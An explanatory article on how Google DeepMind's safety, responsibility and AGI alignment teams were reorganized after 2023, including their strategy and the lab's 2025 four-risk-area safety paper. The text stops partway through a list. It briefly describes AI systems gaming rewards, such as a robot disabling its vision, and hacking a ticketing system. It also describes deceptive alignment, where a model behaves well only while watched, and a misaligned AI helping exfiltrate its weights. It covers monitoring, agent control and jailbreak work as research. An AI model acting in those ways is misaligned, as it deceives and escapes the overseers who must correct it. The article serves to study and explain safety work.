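# Google DeepMind's AGI safety, frontier safety and responsibility teams since the 2023 merger with Google Brain

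## The 2023 merger and the safety groups it brought together

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google created it on April 20, 2023 by merging two research groups it already owned: DeepMind, a London company, and Google Brain, a team within Google Research. The lab develops the Gemini models, which Google builds into its chatbot, search engine and other products. It also works toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the merged lab. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he gave up that post to become the lab's chairman.

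Several groups at Google were working on AI safety when the merger happened, and only some of them joined the new lab. Google regrouped them three times in the first four months of 2024, and again in 2026. In 2025 the lab's safety researchers published a strategy paper that sorted the dangers of AI into four areas, though the lab does not necessarily have a team for each. In misuse, a user deliberately has the AI cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organizations or AI systems interact and no single party could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The earliest public evidence about the teams comes from Google's own announcements.

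### DeepMind, Google Brain and Google Research

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI systems. Many people then considered the idea science fiction, he recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023). Google DeepMind writes in its short history that the lab drew on neuroscience, mathematics and simulation as well as machine learning. Google bought the company in 2014. Its best-known early system, AlphaGo, played the board game Go better than any human. Fortune (2023) reported that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group that worked on ideas without direct applications in Google's products.

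Google Brain was Google's team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its engineers wrote TensorFlow, a software framework for building such networks that many researchers and companies outside Google also adopted. Unlike DeepMind, the team had developed inside Google, as part of the research division.

That division, Google Research, was much broader than Brain. Its staff invented the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, including those that ran OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's early chatbot, Bard. They also worked on algorithms, quantum computing, health, climate, and what Google calls responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency and the social effects of AI products. After Brain left, Google Research was still a large organization with its own safety-related staff.

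### Three kinds of safety work

Misalignment research tries to keep an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office cleaning robot whose designers want a clean office and reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot could earn that reward by disabling its vision so that it finds no messes, or by covering them with something it cannot see through. Under the definition in the lab's 2025 paper, this is misalignment only if the robot in some sense knows that its designers didn't want it to do this, and is otherwise a mistake. The 2016 paper does not make this distinction and treats all such cases as "accidents".

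Work on dangerous capabilities examines what a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. For example, testers might give a model a practice computer network and see whether it can break in. If it can, a criminal with access to the model could use that skill, and so could a misaligned model acting on its own. Google reported in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it had begun to assess the cyber capabilities of large models, since adversaries might turn them into weapons. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that such work at the lab aims to find out whether models can pose catastrophic risks. They added that it had so far focused mainly on misuse, with work on misalignment under way. This kind of work therefore does not belong to any one of the four risk areas, which complicates any attempt to match teams to risks.

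Present-day harms are those that current products can already cause, such as bad medical advice, bias, harmful content and risks to children. One example is bias in Google's image generator, Imagen. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes small internal tests in which Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release the model at that time. The bias appeared without misuse, and nothing suggests that the model produced it knowingly, so it is closest to what the 2025 paper calls a mistake, though the harm is much smaller than those the paper addresses.

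### The groups that existed before the merger

DeepMind's technical safety researchers worked in London as the Technical AGI Safety group, which had at least two subteams by 2022. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once, including work on what happens inside neural networks and how a system's goals can go wrong in training. For every new project, its members had to explain how the work would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects on supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check. One of its proposals was debate, in which two AI agents argue against each other over an answer and a human judges the exchange. This team also did some work on present-day harms, aiming to remove subtle biases and factual errors from language models.

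DeepMind also had ethics and policy staff. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) announced a research unit to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. A separate Long-term Strategy and Governance Team later studied how institutions might prepare for advanced AI. In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, described an internal review committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. The committee met regularly to discuss changes to research areas and identify projects that needed outside advice.

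Google's own groups had a history more closely tied to products and civil rights. In February 2021, Marian Croak, a Google vice president and engineer known for her work on internet telephony, took charge of a new center for responsible AI within Google Research. Hejazi Moghadam announced the appointment in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (2021). Croak's researchers studied the fairness of AI systems and built tools to measure it. They are the "Responsible AI teams" mentioned in later announcements.

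The Responsible Innovation group, or RESIN, was a separate body that reviewed other people's projects. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai set it up in 2018 after helping to write the AI Principles, the company's ethical charter. The group sat in Google's global affairs division, on the corporate side, away from the researchers. Its staff included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers. In 2022 they carried out hundreds of ethics reviews of research and products, and the conversational model LaMDA had gone through eleven by the time Google reported on that year.

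Croak's group did research and made tools, while Gennai's group set policy and did reviews. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) describes a case that involved both. Researchers on Google Translate had made a dataset for studying gender bias. Spanish often drops the subject pronoun, so a program translating into English has to supply "he" or "she" and may choose wrongly. Gennai's reviewers checked the dataset against the AI Principles and recommended that the researchers publish a "data card", a structured document on how they had made and tested the dataset. Croak's team had designed the data card format, and one of its designers helped produce this one. According to Google, a new model that took surrounding sentences into account made 67% fewer gender errors on the dataset than earlier sentence-by-sentence models.

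Google's Trust and Safety group was a central team that dealt with abuse and harmful content across the company's products. It was closely tied to Responsible Innovation from the start, since Gennai had led user research at Trust and Safety before founding Responsible Innovation.

About safety work inside Brain much less is known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the clearest trace. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, gave Google Brain as their affiliation; the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They set out five research problems that they thought engineers could start on with the systems of the day:

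- how to keep a system from doing incidental damage while it pursues its task, as when the cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker;
- how to keep it from gaming its reward;
- how to supervise it when checking every action costs too much;
- how to let it explore without disastrous experiments, such as a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- how to make it behave sensibly in surroundings unlike those in which it learned.

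*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), a post on Google's research blog, presented the paper as an attempt to ground a speculative discussion in real machine learning research. The paper's third problem, "scalable oversight", later gave its name to a line of work at Google DeepMind. But the paper is evidence of what some individuals in Brain cared about in 2016. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August of that year, as the Future of Life Institute (2016) noted when it interviewed him, and Olah followed later. Neither Google nor DeepMind mentioned a safety team in Brain when they announced the merger, though researchers there may have been doing such work without a team name.

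### April 2023: the model builders merge

Google gave speed as its reason for the merger. In *Google DeepMind*, the public version of their messages to staff, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that one focused team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Pichai added that the new unit would help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis told his staff that the work needed greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making.

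Neither man explained how the merger would make the systems safer. Hassabis said Eli Collins would run product, Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Kavukcuoglu would chair a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research. He named no head of safety and no safety team. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who later led its AGI Safety Council, was to help choose the board's members, but Hassabis did not mention a safety role for him. Little can be inferred from this omission, since such notes deal with the top of an organization and DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams already worked for Hassabis and needed no transfer. They joined the new lab with the rest of DeepMind.

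The Responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research. Pichai listed responsible AI last among six fields that the division would continue to work in, and said that it would now report to James Manyika, who already ran a group of teams called Tech & Society. Pichai gave no separate reason for leaving responsible AI there. Jeff Dean, who had overseen Google's AI research, became chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai.

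As a result, the people building Gemini reported to one executive and Croak's fairness researchers reported to another. This arrangement lasted about a year. In January 2024, *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) described a responsible AI design team that was still part of Google Research and worked with product groups across the company.

### January to April 2024: three changes in four months

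The first change came in January 2024, when Google restructured Responsible Innovation, according to Wired. The company's two annual reports are the best source for its reasons, though the two accounts are in tension. In the 2022 report, Google said it had expanded the group and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity to provide "more centralized governance" across all product areas, and called this a milestone. A year later, Google wrote that it was working to integrate and expand many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It wanted a more comprehensive approach across products as generative AI raised new problems such as hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts.

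Google's reviewers also faced a growing workload. They handled more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and most concerned the use of generative models in products. One central team may have been too small for that. The reports don't show whether reviews remained as strict after the dispersal.

The second change came in February 2024, when Google DeepMind formed an AI Safety and Alignment organization, TechCrunch reported. It was led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. Shah and colleagues later listed its three parts. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team continued DeepMind's research into existential risk and was divided into alignment and frontier safety, the lab's name for its work on dangerous capabilities. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the Gemini models then in use. Voices of All in Alignment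 looked for ways to make models respect a range of values and viewpoints.

They listed these parts without giving Google's reason for combining them. The change put one person in charge, for the first time since the merger, of research on future misalignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and at least some of the work on how the current product might affect its users.

The third and largest change moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push* (Robson, 2024) dates the move to April 18, 2024. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same note, he also moved the remaining teams that built models in Google Research to Google DeepMind, so that all such work would be in one place. The two moves look like one decision,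 because researchers who wanted to influence the models had little reason to stay in Google Research if the model builders were leaving.

Pichai also wrote that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing and evaluating AI. He did not name them, but Responsible Innovation is the most likely candidate, given the restructuring three months earlier. He said both moves would bring clearer responsibility and accountability at every level and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

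The table sets the groups as they stood in early 2023 beside their position after the April 2024 moves.

| Group | Early 2023 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | DeepMind | Google DeepMind; their line of work continues in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team |
| Ethics and responsibility staff of DeepMind | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Safety researchers in Brain, if any | Google Research | Google DeepMind, with no team of their own in the announcements |
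| Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| Responsible Innovation (RESIN) | Global affairs division | Restructured; at least part of it probably in Trust and Safety |
| Trust and Safety | Central Google team | Central Google team, with other responsibility teams added |
| Gemini Safety; Voices of All in Alignment | No announced predecessor | Google DeepMind, in the AI Safety and Alignment organization |

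By this point most of the groups were under Hassabis. The main exceptions were Trust and Safety and any remaining ethics reviewers. Google partly reversed this in 2026, when it moved the Responsibility team out of the lab again.

### How far company announcements can be trusted

These documents are good evidence for dates, names and reporting lines. Pichai was writing to the people he was moving, who would have quickly noticed an error. The announcements give little detail on most other points, as Croak's appointment in 2021 shows. Hejazi Moghadam, writing for Google, introduced Croak's center through an interview about her career and her hopes for the field. The news report that KTVZ carried explained that ten existing teams would report to Croak, including the Ethical AI team, and that the change came months after the contentious departure of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher who had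 helped lead that team. Both accounts had the date and the leader right, but the press described a company reorganizing after a public dispute, while Google's post described a beginning.

Headcount is even harder to establish. In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff. A year later, Alex Hanna, who had left the company that February, told Tech Brew (2022) that the initiative had seemed closer to marketing than to reality and that the growth had not happened. Croak replied that her teams were continuing to grow, but gave no figure. The number Google did publish is hard to use. Jana said Croak's and Gennai's teams had more than 200 people combined, but Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* gives "more than 200" as the number of people across the company working full-time to put responsible practices into operation. The two teams may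 have made up nearly all of that workforce, or the figure may have been a convenient round number.

It is even harder to tell from outside how much authority these groups had. Google wrote that its AI Principles reviewers "provide launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a call for a more thorough rework. It also wrote that most reviews by its product fairness testers ended in approval if the product team followed their suggestions. That description does not cover what happened when a team declined to follow them. Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" but did not say which executive could hold back a model on safety grounds.

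A transfer gives researchers a new manager and perhaps moves them closer to the engineers. Only the people doing the work could say whether Croak's former teams saw Gemini models earlier in training after April 2024, or changed more of them.

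## How the AGI safety team describes its own work

The leaders of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) published accounts of what it does and why in August 2024, in a hiring post in early 2025, and in two posts in July 2026. Over those two years, the team kept its purpose of reducing existential risk from AI but changed its view of how much to work on the Gemini models that the public was already using.

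### Make-up and size

According to Rohin Shah and colleagues, the alignment half of the team had subteams in 2024 for topics such as scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The other half, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google's published rules for testing its strongest models and responding to the results. The leaders were Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dafoe also had a team working on AI governance, which Shah counted as separate.

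The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Shah told a reader that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible for its size, depending on who was counted. He left out people who worked on the safety of current products or on making models resist attempts to trick them. Together, the two growth rates nearly double the team, so it would have had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Shah calculated the growth using one arbitrary definition of the team, but he expected other definitions to give similar rates. The percentages don't separate new hires from people who transferred from elsewhere in Google.

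Evidence on the team's later size is indirect. In early 2025 Shah thought Anthropic, a rival lab, probably had a substantially larger safety team. He said his own team was short of people far more than of computing power. In December 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, on the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, that his team was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. The July 2026 posts advertise jobs in every area of the team's work but give no headcount.

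Shah has had a large say in what the team studies. In early 2025 he wrote that researchers could choose their own projects if they found enough collaborators and convinced him that the work could plausibly reduce risk. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. He guessed that his views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up.

### The 2024 case for keeping apart from current products

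One reader of the 2024 account wanted the team to do more work on defences that researchers could test on existing models and improve as new attacks appeared, and thought such work should be part of the team's "bread and butter". Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Google DeepMind seemed better placed for it than a university because it had large amounts of computing power and access to both its models' internals and the systems around them.

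The team replied that the lab already did a lot of this work, mostly in other teams. Gemini Safety, for example, ran automated attacks on Gemini to find its weaknesses. The lab usually published little about this work because it mainly involved putting known techniques into practice, which does not suit research papers.

In its reply, the team also defended the division of labour, arguing that most of the work needed to make a current product safe has little to do with the problems that AGI safety researchers study, especially misalignment. For instance, engineers can stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice without learning much about whether a far more capable system would hide its intentions. The team said that doing only this kind of practical work would slow its research about tenfold.

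That figure was a guess, and it addressed a stronger demand than the reader's, which was for practical work to be a staple, not the team's only activity. The team conceded that practical work can reveal problems researchers would not otherwise think of, and that it needed some experience of applying its methods because it would one day have to do so. It also limited its argument for separation, saying that this held "at least while models are still not that capable".

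ASAT's work also overlapped with Gemini Safety's. In the same discussion, the team acknowledged that several ASAT projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at safety practices that people could test straight away. ASAT was studying activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. An intern at Gemini Safety at the time was the lead author on one of the jailbreak defences the reader had praised.

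### The move toward production

The change began well before the team announced it. In early 2025 Shah wrote that he had once thought his team should work on whatever seemed most important, but now favoured projects that needed a large lab's resources or that Google DeepMind would eventually want to build into its own practice. Around the same time, the team set up a subteam to make models safer in production by using what researchers could learn from their internals. In December Shah told 80,000 Hours that he now had more need for people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and less for people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

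Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting its methods into production. They did not define "midgame", a chess term for the stage between the opening and the endgame. They seem to mean a period when AI is already capable enough to need safeguards against severe harm, but the most powerful systems are still to come.

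Their main example was a new area called Deep Alignment, in which researchers look for improvements to Gemini that are likely to carry over to later systems and then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. The team had previously avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons for the change:

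- **Transfer.** Current models are probably similar enough to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research. Progress in aligning the current ones therefore has a good chance of carrying over.
- **Path dependence.** Choices that developers make now may affect how well-aligned later systems are. Models that reason in readable English today, for example, may make it easier to keep later models readable.
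- **Short timelines.** Gemini models of the near future might themselves drive AI research and help build their own successors. In that case those particular models need to be aligned.

Transfer is the most doubtful of these, since it depends on a resemblance between present systems and systems that nobody has built. Shah and Farquhar offered it as a judgement and cited no experiment for it. If AI research speeds up soon, however, the models that matter are the next few versions of Gemini, and work on them is useful even if none of it carries over to later systems. Shah did not expect this to happen soon. In the December interview, he guessed that AI systems might take a decade to match human AI researchers. For him, at least at that time, work on near-term models was a precaution in case the speed-up came earlier than he expected.

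The team still partly holds its earlier view. In the same month, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they expected much of the work on current AI systems not to generalize to the systems that pose significant risks. This is consistent with the case for Deep Alignment if the team is good at picking the work that will generalize, but that is hard to judge in advance. They also admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to some valuable opportunities with current ones. The reader's 2024 objection now looks stronger, though the team's reply had allowed for a change once models became more capable.

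Growing capability can move a problem across the line, as it did with jailbreaks. By December 2025 Google DeepMind was trying to prevent them, because its models were starting to look strong enough for misuse to be serious. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a year or two earlier the lab had not tried to stop them. Its models were then too weak for any misuse that particularly worried the lab, so a successful jailbreak did little damage.

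Gemini Safety has also been moving toward the kind of work ASAT does. In a job advertisement from about June 2026, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind sought someone to make Gemini "deeply safe and aligned", especially when it works as an agent that plans and acts over long periods. According to the advertisement, filters and refusals are not enough for such agents. The researcher would be part of Gemini Safety but work closely with the AGI safety team.

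The two teams were therefore still separate in mid-2026, but working on Gemini no longer distinguished one from the other. Farquhar and Shah instead distinguished their team by saying it focuses on "more severe harms from more advanced AI" than the rest of the lab does.

### The subteams in 2026

The July 2026 summary is arranged by area of work, while a job advertisement from the same month, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), describes the subteams by their tasks. The two overlap heavily but do not match exactly, so the list below combines them and is not an official organization chart.

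- **Deep alignment** finds and fixes sources of misalignment in future Gemini models.
- **Alignment stress testing** is a new area that appears to cover the simulation of future AGI risks on today's systems.
- **Language model interpretability**, led by Neel Nanda, studies models' internals to solve practical problems, such as finding out why a model behaved suspiciously.
- **Agent control** builds safeguards to limit the damage if an AI agent working inside the lab turns out to be misaligned.
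- **Monitorability** research looks for ways to measure and preserve people's ability to follow a model's reasoning.
- **Amplified oversight** develops training methods, such as debate, for AI that is more capable than its human supervisors.
- **Alignment evaluations** test whether and how a particular model is misaligned.
- **Frontier safety** assesses severe risks from Google's models and advises executives about them under the FSF.
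- **Causal alignment** studies what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions.
- **Research tools** include AI assistants that speed up the team's own safety work.

Google DeepMind prioritized hiring for deep alignment, stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight. Frontier safety, which was half of the team in 2024, was not among these priorities.

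When the first version of the FSF appeared in 2024, ASAT did much of the relevant work itself. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". ASAT assessed risks with many of these teams and had a smaller role in developing safeguards. Partner teams wrote the lab's papers on testing models for cyberattack skills and for harmful manipulation. When Wiblin asked about the persuasion results in a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Shah said that a separate team had done that work and that he was not very familiar with it.

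Work on misaligned AI was more concentrated within ASAT. In mid-2026 Google DeepMind was recruiting for a "Frontier Safety Loss of Control team" there, to prepare Google for using AI systems internally that might pursue goals nobody intended. Google's security staff also helped build the monitoring for such systems and, in December 2025, were hiring their own engineers for it. A headcount of ASAT would therefore miss many of the people who work on dangerous capabilities, and perhaps some who work on misalignment.

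### Leadership and authority

By July 2026 Shah led the team, according to a post by Farquhar and Shah that does not mention the other leaders from 2024. Dragan was still his manager in December 2025. Shah told 80,000 Hours that she had started as head of safety and had since become co-lead of Gemini post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. This gave the safety team direct access to someone with power over the product. But the executive who passed on its warnings was also responsible for getting Gemini ready, and those two duties could conflict.

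Wiblin asked whether the team could veto the training or release of a model it considered unsafe. Shah said the team's role was advisory. If he saw a serious problem, he would take it to Dragan, who could raise it one level higher and recommend against a launch. If Pichai disagreed, his decision would stand. Shah also objected to the question's premise, because he did not think a safety team should treat its company as an adversary. In his view, the team's job was to give decision-makers the right information.

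Shah said that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to command of many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so the lab can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He thought outsiders would predict the lab's behaviour fairly well if they treated it as apathetic, although he believed that it did care. This account of the team's power is more candid than anything in Google's announcements, though Shah said in the interview that he spoke only for himself.

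All these accounts predate the lab's restructuring in August 2026, so the chain of command may have changed since. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed model delays and a series of prominent departures.

### Checking the team's account of itself

These texts are the best source for the team's reasoning, because only its members know why they dropped one kind of project and took up another. But most of the texts are partly recruitment material, and the team has an interest in making its work look important. Its admissions, such as having missed opportunities, deserve particular trust because they do little to attract applicants.

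In early 2025 Shah listed six things he hoped to achieve by the end of the year, and guessed that the team would manage four or five of them in spirit. The table compares his list with what he and Farquhar reported in July 2026.

| Goal for the end of 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a roadmap for AGI safety | The team published it in 2025 |
| Develop safeguards against misuse, and sketch an argument that they would be sufficient | The team contributed to safeguards but published little of this work; the summary lists no such sketch |
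| Build more tests of whether models can scheme, and ways to monitor them for deception | The team published tests of stealth and situational awareness, and helped to add monitoring to AI agents used inside Google |
| Study how well a model's written reasoning works for monitoring, and what might spoil it | The team published several papers |
| Show that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task | Experiments were continuing, with no published results |
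| Have safeguards ready that read a model's internals and outperform those that rely on its behaviour | Such safeguards were in production; the summary does not compare their performance |

The roadmap and the research on written reasoning are clear successes, and the work on monitoring and on models' internals made progress. Debate is the clearest shortfall, at least in public. It is also the goal most directly concerned with supervising AI more capable than people, which Farquhar and Shah still regard as essential in the long run. Progress on debate may be slow only because the problem is hard. But a team that spends more time on production has less time for such research, and Farquhar and Shah expect the share of effort going into implementation to keep rising, though they do not say how large it is.

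The team's claims about its influence are harder to check. Shah and Farquhar believe their work helped persuade other researchers that a model's written reasoning is worth monitoring and preserving. They also credit the FSF with getting Google to develop safeguards well before it needed them. Both claims are plausible, but researchers at several other organizations co-wrote the best-known paper on monitoring written reasoning, and nobody outside Google can tell what the company would have done without the FSF. As evidence that Google was serious, Shah pointed out in an early 2025 post that many people across the company had to agree before it could publish the framework. He also accepted that not all of them took AGI safety seriously, and that more immediate pressures sometimes took priority over it.

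## The four risk areas in the 2025 safety paper

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety roadmap that Shah had listed among his goals for the year. The 145-page paper explains how the lab intends to build AGI without severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah, Irpan and 28 co-authors, including Legg, Dafoe and Dragan, call it a research agenda with many problems still open. It is good evidence of how the lab's safety researchers divide up the dangers of AI and which ones they want to work on, but weaker evidence of what Google will do, because it does not bind the company.

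### The definitions and the sorting principle

- **Misuse.** The user intends the harm and the developer does not, as when a hacker gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that hold up when human overseers examine them.
- **Mistakes.** The harm follows directly from a short sequence of outputs, and the AI does not know that it will. An AI running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a power cut.
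- **Structural risks.** Several parties interact, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. One example is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities.

Shah and colleagues group harms by the measures that could prevent them, which depend largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. A developer can guard against hostile users by vetting them, monitoring them or cutting off their access, but these measures do little against a hostile AI already at work inside the company. Ordinary testing helps a lot when nobody is hostile, though testing a single system achieves little if the problem comes from incentives or culture.

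For this reason the paper avoids headings such as "cyberattacks" or "loss of control". The first International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as one risk, but the DeepMind paper divides it among three areas. It is misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI loose, misalignment if an AI escapes control and nobody wanted it to, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over decisions until they no longer have real control.

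The paper also says that the areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the lab, which would be both misalignment and misuse. According to the paper, combining the measures for each area should work in such cases, though some combinations may need measures of their own. A lab could accept these categories and still have good reasons not to set up a separate team for each.

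### What it means for an AI to know

The paper uses a very broad sense of "know" to separate misalignment from mistakes. Under its definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the AI could in principle predict it, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could train a simple detector to read it from the model's internal activity.

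The paper's examples include a system that rejects more loan applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to their protected status, and a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. Neither system has to be scheming to be misaligned. The bias in Google's image generator, Imagen, is probably misalignment by this fuller test, since the model presumably learned it in training, though it looks like a mistake under the short definition.

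A mistake has an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies outside the model. For example, an AI might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral. Another of the paper's examples is harder to classify. An AI takes a sarcastic remark seriously and suggests adding glue to pizza to hold the cheese on. The paper counts this as a mistake, but the AI was unable to recognize a joke, which is a fact about the model at least as much as about the world.

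The broad definition is useful because it places the reason for every misalignment harm somewhere in the model, so overseers who understood everything the model knew, and judged it correctly, could catch every case. They would still miss mistakes, because finding those requires looking at the setting in which the AI works. The paper presents such complete oversight as a principle to aim for, without certainty that it will work in practice.

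In another respect, the definition is narrow. Other researchers have used "alignment" for a wider set of problems, including how to make many AI systems serve many people whose aims conflict. Andrew Critch and David Krueger called this "multi-multi alignment", and Shah and colleagues place most harms from its failure under structural risks. If every company's AI faithfully pursued that company's goals, and together they left everyone worse off, no single system would be misaligned in the paper's sense. Google DeepMind's misalignment research therefore need not address such outcomes.

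*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that introduced the paper, defines misalignment more loosely, as an AI pursuing a goal different from human intentions. In its example, someone asks an AI to book cinema tickets, and the AI hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. This definition doesn't require the AI to cause harm or to act knowingly, and it doesn't specify whose intentions count.

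It may be better to define misalignment without requiring harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, objected that a model can be misaligned without causing harm, if it brings about results importantly different from those its makers or users intended. A model that behaves well only while it expects to be watched may have done no damage yet, but its developer would want to know. The paper seems to support this view in substance, because the risk it treats as most concerning is deceptive alignment, in which an AI has a long-term goal that its developers do not want, knows this, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Such a system could appear harmless throughout testing.

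### Where the scheme came from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in ways that nobody intended. They thought this split directed attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system failed. They proposed adding a "structural perspective", which means considering how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

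They illustrated this with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same, and the 2025 paper's definition of structural risks closely follows their approach. The paper cites their article, and Dafoe co-wrote both. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, credits the article with introducing the idea.

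The 2025 paper differs from the earlier scheme in two ways. It splits the old category of accidents into misalignment, where an AI works against its developers, and mistakes, where it gets something wrong. It also makes structural risks a separate area, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had treated structure as a way of looking at any risk, including those that first appear to be accidents.

A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows why the second change matters. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot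 and Dafoe considered these incentives an essential part of the explanation. Under the 2025 definition, the crash is probably not a structural risk, because one decision to leave the emergency braking enabled could have prevented it.

The terms are not settled either. Dragan and colleagues, in the lab's blog post, used "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes", as did Clark (2025) in a summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 407*. In the blog post, "accidents" excludes misalignment, which has its own category.

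### Severe harm and the background assumptions

The four areas apply to AI harms of any size, but the paper deals only with severe ones. An unfair loan decision, for example, counts as misalignment under the scheme but is outside the paper's scope. The paper leaves the exact threshold for severity to society. It excludes harm that already happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and treats the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe.

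For most harms, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. They think severe harms require precautions before there is clear evidence of danger. They cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. But researchers taking this approach may spend years preparing for dangers that never come, or choose precautions that do more harm than good.

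"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives an example of the level of AI it covers: a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence, which would far exceed this level, to later work. Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that some experts question the concept of AGI. The strategy does not depend heavily on that concept, because different severe harms require different abilities, which may appear at different times.

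Four background assumptions guided the choice of methods:

- AI will not necessarily stop at human ability, so people will need AI's help to supervise it.
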